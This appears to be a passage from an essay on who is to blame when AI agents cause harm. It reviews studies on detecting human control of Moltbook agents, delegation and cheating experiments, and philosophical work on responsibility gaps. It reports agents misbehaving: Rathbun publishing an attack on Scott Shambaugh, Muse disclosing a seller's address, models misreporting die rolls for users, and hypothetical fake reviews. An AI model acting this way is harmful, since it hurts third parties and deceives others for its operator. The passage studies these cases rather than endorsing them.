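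Permissions show what the operator made possible, and when, but not who used them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where agents can post jobs for people, warns that a post sent with an API key (a password for programs) doesn't prove that an agent acted by itself, because people can use the keys too. The study therefore looked for further signs, such as reused templates and bursts of posts. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which is good evidence that software did the posting, but a script somebody wrote for the purpose would produce the same pattern.

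### Timing and the 54% figure

Timing has received the most study, largely because anyone can see when an account posts. Shambaugh's claim that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook comes from a timing study, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), but the study found something different.

Li's method relies on the timer in OpenClaw, the software that most agents on Moltbook used. Because of the timer, an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent does so whenever they feel like it. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap (the coefficient of variation). An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts,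 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 29.9% as unclear and 54.8% as human-influenced.

The figure is a share of accounts, not of activity. "Human-influenced" covers far more than people posing as agents. If someone told a genuine agent to write a post about crabs right now, the agent's score would rise even though it wrote the post itself. The figure also doesn't describe Moltbook as a whole, because Li had to leave out the 82% of accounts that had posted too little. The 5,387 accounts that scored above 1 were less than 10% of all accounts in the data.

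Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the main check on the method came from a security breach that closed Moltbook for 44 hours. The breach cancelled every agent's login, and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that irregular accounts had attentive operators, who noticed and reconnected them first.

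That is a reasonable reading, but the same paper also reports a large share of regular accounts in the first few days after the restart. The paper attributes this to agents on timers, which needed no reconnecting and resumed before their operators did. The two explanations contradict each other. Promotional language and the owners' profiles, which are other possible signs of human involvement, had no clear relationship with timing.

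Lewis accepts that very regular timing can prove that a machine is posting, but thinks irregular timing is much weaker evidence of human influence, because agents also post off schedule for technical reasons. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for about five days, goes silent for two days because its operator's laptop is off, and then posts once more. It would score above 1.4, well inside the human-influenced range, even though nobody prompted it.

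Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents on Moltbook had irregular timing even though they were plainly automated. Their measure appears to include comments, which Li left out because an agent may answer those as they arrive, so the two results are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues applied Li's threshold to their own sample and flagged 2,142 agents, about half of those with enough posts to score. They then made a sensible change of method, requiring at least three of four signs of a human schedule, including long inactive stretches and few posts overnight. This flagged 942 agents, or about 22%, less than half as many as before.

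Researchers still use the idea, but with more cautious labels. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, describes regular timing only as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior". *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) acknowledges that some of the content may be human imitation. None of these studies measured how many people typed posts themselves and passed them off as an agent's, so the 54% figure is not a measure of the share of fake agents.

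Timing also has a more basic weakness as evidence about a malfunction claim, because it can suggest when a person stepped in but not what they had asked for beforehand. Four accounts produced almost a third of the comments in Li's initial data. When two of them commented on the same post, the gap was typically 12 seconds, and Li infers that one person controlled all four. If so, a person arranged activity whose timing was mechanical. An operator who tells an agent to insult a neighbour every four hours will leave the same regular pattern as one whose agent does it unasked.

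The times when an agent is active can also mislead. Shambaugh plotted Rathbun's activity by hour of the day, which might have hinted at when its operator slept. He concluded that the chart mostly reflected when Americans were awake, because the agent spent so much time answering them. His method and data are on The Shamblog.

### Writing style and what the operator does next

Writing style can help show whether a person or a model wrote a message, though agents pick up habits from their operators. Luo and colleagues compared the language of agents' posts with that of their owners' posts on X. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.287 for an agent and its own owner and 0.205 for random pairs. That resemblance is too weak to identify anybody by itself. If an abusive message contains one of the operator's favourite phrases, the operator may have written it, or the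 agent may have learned the phrase from months of conversation.

What the operator does after finding out can be more informative. Robb wrote to the buyer, changed his instructions and published screenshots within days, roughly as one would expect of someone who was surprised. An operator who learns that an agent is abusing a stranger and leaves it running has at least accepted what it does from then on, whatever caused the first message.

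An apology is easy to fake, particularly with a language model's help. Willingness to hand over complete logs is better evidence of honesty, because an honest operator loses some privacy by doing so, while a dishonest one can be ruined.

### A worked example

An investigator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a missing log should count. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an investigator has looked at Marta's settings, her business and her quick apology, and thinks there is a 60% chance that she never ordered the reviews, as she claims. The only logs were on her computer, and she deleted them the day after the review site contacted her.

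The investigator must next estimate how often operators in Marta's position would delete their logs. An honest operator has good reason to keep logs that would clear her, but she might panic and delete them, or wipe everything to get rid of the agent. Suppose 10% of honest operators and 50% of dishonest ones would delete the logs. Among 100 operators like Marta, the result would look like this.

| | Deleted the logs | Kept the logs | Total |
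|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Lying | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Marta is one of the 26 who deleted their logs, and only 6 of those are telling the truth, so the chance that she is honest has dropped from 60% to 23%, even though nobody has learned what was in the logs. If she had kept them, it would have risen to 73% (54 out of 74) before anyone read them.

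The investigator can also apply the rule using odds. The odds that Marta is honest start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Honest operators are one-fifth as likely as dishonest ones to delete their logs, so the investigator multiplies 1.5 by 0.2 and gets odds of 0.3 to 1, or about a 23% chance that she is honest.

The result depends on that fraction. If the software erases its logs every week whatever the operator does, honest and dishonest operators lose them equally often, so the fraction is 1 and the estimate for Marta stays at 60%. If her provider has a full copy of the logs, the investigator can read it and hardly needs the calculation. The operator of Rathbun deleted the agent's machine after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown, and that request is a fairly innocent reason for the deletion. But Shambaugh had also appealed for the history of the configuration file, so an honest operator had a reason to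 save that history first. Anyone who starts from Shambaugh's 75% chance that the agent acted without direction should probably end up somewhat lower.

### What blocks attribution

For most agents, the operator or the provider holds the best evidence. Muse runs on Meta's computers, and Singleton has said that Meta could technically look inside a user's virtual machine but that its rules forbid this. Meta plans a version that would remove this access. Users would gain privacy, but Meta might then be unable to say whether a user had given an instruction, even if the user's victim had a very good reason to ask.

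If an operator uses several providers, each company has only part of the record. One may have the request to research a person and another the request to draft a post, and each request may look harmless by itself. To reconstruct the sequence, an investigator has to find out which companies were involved, get data from each and match the times. If the operator runs a model on their own computer, no provider has a copy of the logs. They are ordinary files that the operator can edit as easily as delete.

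When an account is anonymous, its user has to be identified before anyone can establish what the user intended. In one of Krook's scenarios, an agent commits a crime and nobody can establish intent because the user is anonymous. When Shambaugh was looking for Rathbun's operator, he asked anyone who came forward to post a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible way to screen out hoaxers, since only someone with access to the account can do it, but it doesn't show what that person had told the agent to do.

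Moltbook required owners to confirm their agents with a post on X, and 85% of the agents that had posted by early February had a linked account. But the breach exposed the keys of about 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media found that anyone could use the open database to post as any of them. While the database was open, a verified link didn't prove that the agent or its owner had written a given post.

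Knowing the operator personally doesn't solve the problem either. Leonardo Borges built an agent called Liv, gave it a photo and its own phone number, and added it to group chats with his friends on WhatsApp and Signal. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes two months of this and interviews with twelve people in the chats. When Liv sent a message, Borges might have just asked for it, a standing instruction might have produced it, or Liv might have acted without any instruction. All three looked the same in the chat. Borges and Gill note that this makes it easy for an operator to say, "Oh, that was Liv, not me."

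Borges's account of who had done what wasn't reliable. He told one group that Liv had organised some lunches "completely independently". Liv replied that he had given it a credit card and access to his Gmail, and that "the rest was natural consequence". On another occasion, a friend pretended to be Borges to authorise Liv to act for him. Liv caught this by checking the message's metadata, which showed where it came from. If it hadn't, the group would have seen the result as an ordinary message from Liv.

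Borges studied his own agent among friends, so the study can't show how often people would use the excuse when something serious was at stake. Other people probably face the same difficulty as his friends, though, because messaging apps show who sent a message but not why. His friends had no record of what prompted the agent's actions and could only ask him. Borges and Gill want the people affected to have a record of whether each action came from a request, a standing instruction or the agent's own initiative.

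## Whether delegating to a machine makes people behave worse

Borges could have blamed Liv for anything that went badly in the group chats. People who expect to have such an excuse might ask an agent to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Economists studied this with human go-betweens long before AI agents existed.

### Delegating to a person

Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides some money and another has to accept the result. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to hire the agents who gave away the least, so they could be selfish without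 explicitly asking for a selfish split.

Delegation doesn't always have this effect. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), participants chose whether to divide the money themselves or pass the decision to an agent, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps the most selfish participants kept it because they expected an agent to give away more than they wanted.

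Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, describe the effect Hamman and colleagues found as a spreading of responsibility, in which the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. Their own experiments tested whether the victims also see responsibility as spread in this way.

Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to share. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A could also hand the choice to B, who earned the same as A and so faced the same temptation. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group. The main version had 144 participants, and all seven versions together had 920.

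An A who chose the unfair split lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. Many participants seem to have expected this, since 17% of As delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice for A, with expected earnings of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

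In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, A lost 2.98 points in punishment, compared with 4.64 when A chose that split directly. Delegating to the die reduced A's punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a person had reduced it by more than two-thirds.

When the die chose the fair split, A lost only 0.56 points, despite having made the same decision. Operators who set up their agents equally carelessly may also be treated unequally, depending on whose agent happens to hurt somebody. The comparison with AI agents is limited, however, because a die has fixed, public odds and nobody can influence it by hinting at the result they want.

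### Choosing not to look

People can also avoid responsibility by not finding out what their choice will do. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose either to take $6 and leave the other player $1 or to take $5 and leave $5. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% chose the equal split.

In a second version, the dictators didn't know how their choice would affect the other player. Taking $6 was equally likely to leave that player with $1 or with $5, and the dictators could find out which by clicking a button, for free. 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and learned that taking $6 would leave the other player with $1, only 25% took it.

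Dana and colleagues conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Spiekermann mentions a more charitable explanation, which is that some people sincerely think fairness demands less of them when they are uncertain. That wouldn't explain why so many chose to stay uncertain when they could have learned the answer with one click.

The finding has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty percent avoided easily available information about how their actions would affect others, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when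 participants received the information automatically.

An operator who turns off approval prompts and never reads the agent's sent messages is much like a dictator who doesn't click the button. Rathbun's operator told the agent to respond without asking, and so had arranged not to know what it said, whatever the motive. But reading an agent's messages takes time, and clicking the button took almost none, so an operator's failure to look is weaker evidence of wanting an excuse than a dictator's failure to click.

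### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested the effect of using a machine as the go-between. They recruited 597 people in the United States, who each watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly. Reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

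Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to have a simple program report the rolls for them, and Köbis and colleagues varied how these participants instructed it.

| How participants reported | What cheating involved | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Entering a false number | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | Stating, for example, that the program should report a 1 as a 6 | About 75% |
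| Through examples | Choosing training data in which the reports were too high | About 50% |
| Through a vague goal | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those who were offered a program used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as before, so the result doesn't depend on forcing people to delegate.

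The researchers hadn't expected the fall from 95% to 75%. Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie explicitly, so vagueness can't explain why more of them cheated. Cheating may have been easier because they wrote the rules once, in advance, and didn't have to enter a false number while looking at the real one.

The dial clearly encouraged cheating, but some of the gap between 50% and 15% may come from the number of options. The dial had seven positions, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who moved it one notch from that end counted as a cheat, just like someone who turned it all the way. People probably weren't choosing at random, because most of those who wrote rules, which took more effort, did so honestly. The result also held when the dial had different labels.

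### Why a vague goal matters

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. Someone who turns a dial towards "maximize profit" can get the same money as someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6", without having to write an obvious lie. The participants probably understood what the program would do, since most people in a separate group predicted its behavior correctly when the researchers showed them the training examples.

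In one version of the bakery case, Marta never ordered fake reviews but told her agent to do whatever it took to top the local rankings. The experiment is a reason to be suspicious of such an instruction, because people who would never write the order may still want the result. If the log contains no order, that is good evidence that the operator didn't request the act, but much weaker evidence that the operator didn't hope for it.

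Operators usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a machine. They described about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating. This is close to the result for explicit rules and far below the roughly 85% of people who cheated with the dial.

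Independent raters thought that 40% of the same instructions asked for cheating. Hints may account for some of the difference, because the writer of a hint could call it honest and a reader could reasonably disagree. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

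Participants in this task asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked human agents to. The large increase in dishonesty is relative to people who did the job themselves. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development warns in its public summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that "people request dishonest behavior from AI systems". That is true, but in this task it was also true of human agents.

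A fourth study did find a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. They then gave human or machine agents instructions for declaring this income. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of it and machines to declare 82.9%.

Delegating to a machine can also make people more generous, at least in some games. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) concerns a game in which group members pay into a common pot and may all lose their money if the total is too low. The players therefore have a selfish reason to make sure enough money goes in. A spammer has no comparable reason to hold back, since other people suffer most of the harm.

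### Whether the go-between refuses

A dishonest request does no harm if the go-between turns it down. Köbis and colleagues passed the participants' die-roll instructions to 975 people, many of whom refused to cheat even though they earned more if they followed the instructions. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, which meant reporting all sixes or declaring no income.

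The language models complied much more often, carrying out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. If 20 out of 100 people ask for full cheating, human agents who comply 40% of the time would cheat for 8 of them, while models that comply 95% of the time would cheat for 19, even though the people giving the instructions are no more dishonest.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current agents would respond. But a general reminder to be honest can be a poor safeguard, since three of the four models usually cheated in the die-roll task even after the researchers added one. The most effective addition was a sentence at the end of the user's message that explicitly prohibited misreporting the die.

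The researchers also let participants choose between agents based on their past reports. As in the experiments by Hamman and colleagues, participants preferred the dishonest ones. Participants were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

After trying the alternatives, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, and this preference was strongest among the honest. If the same is true outside the laboratory, cheats will be overrepresented among the people who hand such tasks to agents. But reporting ten die rolls takes little effort, and people may be much more willing to delegate answering 200 emails.

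### How observers share out the blame

A malfunction claim also has to persuade other people. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had three groups of 52 to 56 people read different versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Participants then rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, on a scale from 0 to 100.

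| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Leaving the method to the AI reduced the user's blame by 37 points, and leaving the goal to it as well made almost no further difference. Participants therefore blamed a user who gave a vague goal about as much as one whose AI had pursued its own plan. If people generally judge this way, a vague instruction makes an operator feel less bad about the request and also leads other people to blame the operator less.

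However, the story was favourable to the user in some respects. "Make money" is a fairly innocent request, and participants might have been harsher if the user had added "do whatever it takes". Participants also knew exactly what the user had said, whereas in a real dispute the operator may be the only person who knows.

These ratings don't show whether using a machine protects the user from blame better than using a person would, because no version had the user delegate the hacking to a person. Other experiments suggest that a machine protects the user less. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegating a decision to a die protected people less than delegating it to another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that, after a bad moral outcome, people held a human more responsible if the human's teammate was an AI than if it was another person.

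In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had acted selfishly on advice from a human or an AI. They shifted slightly more responsibility to the human adviser (37.79 points) than to the AI (35.74), but punished the decision-maker just as much in both cases.

Other results seem to conflict with these. The background section of *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites three experiments. In the first, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In the second, a human and an automated system shared the driving, and when both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less. In the third, people blamed a human and a robot about equally. Carro and Lagnado cite research on everyday collaboration in which participants were more likely to hold the AI responsible.

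Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether the machine gets more blame than the human working with it from whether that human would get less blame with a human partner. In an invented example, observers give an AI hacker 74 points of blame and its user 50, but would give a human hacker 90 and the person who hired him 35. The AI gets more blame than its user, but the user would have received less blame for hiring a person. None of the experiments described here tested exactly that case.

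The results of the driving experiments still conflict, perhaps partly because the machine seems to have more freedom in some than in others. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study mostly blamed the user when the AI only followed orders, and mostly blamed the AI when it made its own choices. Believing that the agent made its own decisions seems to lead people to blame the operator less, which helps explain why "it went rogue" appeals to operators.

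Operators may also benefit when people think about the company behind the agent. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. This reduced the causal role they gave the user, but not the role they gave the AI. In a study cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

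### From cheating to cruelty

The findings on dishonesty apply fairly directly to spam and fake reviews, which also benefit the operator at other people's expense. They are much harder to apply to bullying, because the die-roll cheats took at most 25 cents from a research budget, and none of the experiments described here had participants use an AI to bully someone they knew.

Köbis and colleagues connect their results to moral disengagement, psychologists' term for the ways people persuade themselves that a harmful act isn't really wrong or isn't their doing. A bully who uses an agent could plausibly persuade himself in the same way. If he tells the agent to "deal with" a former colleague, he doesn't have to write the insults or even read them.

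But delegation might increase bullying less than it increases cheating. A cheat gets all the money however he instructs the program, while a bully may want to choose the words himself or want the victim to know who sent them, and an agent would take away some of that satisfaction. A vague instruction also gives a bully less of an excuse than it gives a cheat, because there are many honest ways to make money, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for sending one person forty messages in a weekend. However, an agent also saves the bully effort and spares him the victim's reaction, which could encourage bullying.

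To test this directly, researchers could have a stranger provoke participants, then ask some of them to write a reply and let others set the tone of an AI's reply on a dial from "polite" to "harsh". If people treat cruelty as they treat cheating, the AI's replies should be nastier than the ones people write themselves. The experiment would only measure a brief quarrel between strangers, since deliberately provoking people who know each other would be much harder to justify.

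The closest evidence comes from research on punishment. According to *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity*, people imposed physical punishments on serious wrongdoers out of a desire for retribution when they could plausibly deny that motive. Deniability can therefore encourage harshness as well as greed, at least towards people who seem to deserve it, and harassers often think that their targets do. In two of the studies, subtle hints that somebody might be watching suppressed the effect. Operators might also hold back if they expected someone else to read their instructions, but the participants in these studies were punishing wrongdoers rather than pursuing a private grudge.

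## Who is to blame when nobody gave the order

The experiments on blame suggest that people blame an operator less when the agent seems to have made its own decisions. Whether they should is a moral question, and philosophers were arguing about learning machines two decades before consumer agents appeared.

On most accounts of moral responsibility, people are to blame for a harm only if they could have prevented it and they knew, or should have known, that their conduct might lead to it. If a guest turns on a tap and a cracked pipe nobody knew about floods the flat below, the guest helped to cause the flood but isn't to blame for it.

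An AI agent seems to weaken two conditions for blame, the operator's control over an act and knowledge of it. An operator who is asleep can't stop the agent from sending a message, and may not even know that the recipient exists. The operator of Rathbun, the agent that published an article attacking the matplotlib volunteer Scott Shambaugh, claims not to have seen the article before publication.

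### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harm that nobody could fairly be blamed for. He contrasted them with ordinary products such as candles. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. He then imagined a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer didn't program the dog to gallop, and the child's parents didn't ask it to.

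His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it picks up while it is running, and not only on its original program.
3. Its makers and operators therefore can't predict its particular actions.
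4. They often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or would cost too much to watch.
5. So nobody has enough control over some of its actions.
6. So nobody can justly be held responsible for those actions.

Matthias added that society can't realistically do without such machines and must therefore find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised the same problem for autonomous weapons and considered the designers and the commanding officer among those who might be blamed. Krook applies the argument to AI agents. Their behaviour depends on the provider's instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates and the results its tools return, and no one person controls all of them.

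The second premise fits consumer agents fairly well. The underlying model usually stays the same while the agent runs, but the agent reads strangers' comments, keeps notes and may edit its own configuration file.

The fourth premise fits them much less well. Matthias had in mind a program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist, and a system that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building. Nobody could check every decision the lift system makes, but a person can read a blog post before an agent publishes it. Rathbun's operator was available to do this but told the agent not to ask. Matthias also includes cases where supervision is too expensive, but saving a hobbyist ten minutes is a poor reason to expose a stranger to an attack. A remote clinic may have no good alternative to its diagnostic program, but most people could manage without an agent that looks for customers.

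### The computer as scapegoat

Eight years before Matthias, Nissenbaum (1996) warned in *Accountability in a computerized society* that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. One of her concerns was that people would use the computer as a scapegoat. Once they have blamed the machine, they tend to stop asking what anyone did to cause the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which revisits her argument for machine learning, describes her comparing this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which caused the injury but didn't intend anything.

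An agent is a harder case than a bullet because it selects its words and sometimes its targets. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models still can't be morally responsible, because responsibility requires the ability to make commitments and author one's actions, which a system that generates probable text lacks. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the simpler reason that blaming something is pointless if blame can't affect it.

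People blame machines anyway. When Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 computer science students, 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Borges and Gill describe a woman in a group chat who was hurt that the agent Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) complained that people had blamed an algorithm for British students' grades, while those who had specified how it worked kept their jobs.

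Matthias blames nobody rather than the machine, so Nissenbaum's warning doesn't refute him, but it is a reason to check whether nobody is in fact to blame. The handbook chapter distinguishes between having no culprit and having one we can't find. If you step in chewing gum, somebody is to blame for dropping it, even though you will never learn who. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people had made mistakes, and it was hard to work out each one's share of the blame.

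Many disputes about agents resemble the gum or the ferry. Rathbun's anonymous operator is hard to identify but certainly exists. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions owners who are hard to identify because they hide their control of an agent behind shell companies. It also describes an owner who dies while the agent keeps running. This case comes closer to a real gap in responsibility, since there may be nobody left who knows that the agent exists or can turn it off.

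### Blame for taking the risk

The handbook chapter's main reply to Matthias is the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car during the seizure, but most people would still hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. The chapter compares this to an officer who arms a child soldier. The officer can't control what the child does next, but is responsible if the child kills civilians.

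In both examples, the relevant control lies in the earlier decision to take the risk. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, likewise argues that commanders do have control over whether their autonomous weapons cause harm. If this is right, an agent's unpredictable actions don't show that its operator lacked sufficient control, because an operator who can't predict a particular message can still decide whether to let the agent send messages at all.

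The reply works only if the operator could have foreseen the harm, and whether they could depends on how precisely we describe it. Hardly any operator could foresee an 1,100-word article about Scott Shambaugh. Every operator can foresee that something might go wrong, but if that were enough, everyone who ran an agent would be to blame for everything it did. A sensible test is whether the operator could have foreseen the harm in enough detail to take a useful precaution. Foreseeing that the agent may publish something nasty about a person who gets in its way is enough, because it gives the operator a reason to require approval before the agent writes about anyone.

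Even a foreseeable risk can be worth taking. A driver whose seizures have stopped and whose doctor has cleared them to drive seems much less blameworthy than one who has ignored medical advice. Simpson and Müller, who discuss how reliable killer robots would have to be, argue that even some lethal malfunctions could be permissible. If so, some harm from a carefully run email agent must be permissible too. The handbook chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. So the reply doesn't close Matthias's gap completely, but it greatly reduces the number of cases in which operators escape blame.

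### Blame and the duty to answer

If an apparently healthy tree in your garden falls on a neighbour's greenhouse, you aren't to blame. You still ought to explain what happened, remove the tree and check the one next to it.

Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. People who are to blame for a harm almost always owe such an account. People who didn't directly cause the harm may owe one too, for example because they can best explain it or can afford to compensate the victim. An operator who holds the agent's logs can usually explain the harm best.

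Separating blame from compensation also helps account for luck. If two operators are equally careless and only one of their agents hurts somebody, they deserve equal blame for the carelessness, but only one has a victim to compensate.

The handbook chapter goes further and doubts that a responsibility gap would be a moral disaster. A programmer can often fix a fault without anyone being punished, and there are other ways to show that a victim matters, such as holding a funeral for a dead soldier. A prominent correction might partly serve this purpose for someone an agent has smeared. But an operator who only has to apologise and change a setting may have little reason to be more careful next time, so the duty to answer can't replace blame where somebody deserves it.

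### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the designers had given them misleading information, and the managers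 had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver's job was to take over in an emergency, which people do badly after long periods of just watching.

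Approval prompts can put an agent's operator in a similar position. If somebody approves 200 actions a day, a provider can show that a human authorised every one, although nobody could have thought carefully about each. Matt Robb, the seller whose address Muse gave to a buyer, was in much the same position after he pressed "Allow Always". An essay on AIhub adds that people in this position also catch errors unnoticed, and that the AI gets the credit. An operator who deletes ten bad drafts a week makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

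Elish doesn't think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already traced the fault by the time the story came out. Her evidence is a few prominent accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often people misplace blame this way.

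Her argument is also a much better defence for some operators than for others. The term suits someone who trusted a confusing prompt, but not someone who removed the prompts. The staff at Three Mile Island didn't design the control room and couldn't redesign it during their shift, whereas Rathbun's operator chose the agent's set-up and could have changed it at any time.

### Four operators

Karl, an invented operator, tells his agent to insult a former colleague every evening. He controls the agent and knows what it is doing, so he is to blame. He is still to blame if the agent picks the words, just as he would be if he had paid a man to shout at her. He owes it to her to stop the messages immediately, remove anything public, apologize, repair the damage and tell her the truth. If he claims that the agent malfunctioned, she won't know that somebody who knows her wanted to hurt her, and she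 may misjudge her own safety.

If the account on The Shamblog is accurate, Rathbun's operator ran an agent with a combative configuration and did not supervise it. This was careless rather than malicious, and it deserves less blame than Karl's conduct. In February 2026 few people had heard of an agent attacking someone like this. But an operator who tells an agent not to stand down and gives it a public blog should expect it to quarrel with somebody. Such an operator owes the target a correction wherever the false claims appeared, a full record of the instructions, and an apology that admits the harm. Rathbun's operator gave Shambaugh only part of the record and a conditional apology.

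If Marta, the baker in the earlier example, took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen the eleven fake reviews of her rival, she isn't to blame for them. She still has to get the reviews removed, tell the site and the rival what happened, and share the logs, because this takes her little effort and nobody else can easily do it.

It is harder to say whether Marta should also pay for the customers her rival lost. She ran the agent for her own benefit and the rival had no say in it, which is a good reason for her to pay. But everybody imposes small risks on others, and Marta did what anyone could reasonably ask. Matthias notes that societies often spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, so neither baker would have to bear the loss alone.

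Now suppose Marta learns about the reviews on Monday morning but leaves the agent running until Friday because it also handles her cake orders. It posts another thirty. She was blameless for the first eleven reviews, but she meets both conditions for blame for the later thirty, because she knew what the agent was doing and could have stopped it in a minute. The malfunction claim explains how the harm began, but she is responsible for her decision to let it continue. The same would be true if a hijacker had started it or if the cause were never found.

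The person running the agent deserves a reasonable time to react to a complaint, and she should pause the agent rather than delete it, so that the records survive. A credible complaint is enough to require a pause even if she hasn't read it, since otherwise she could avoid blame by refusing to read her messages.

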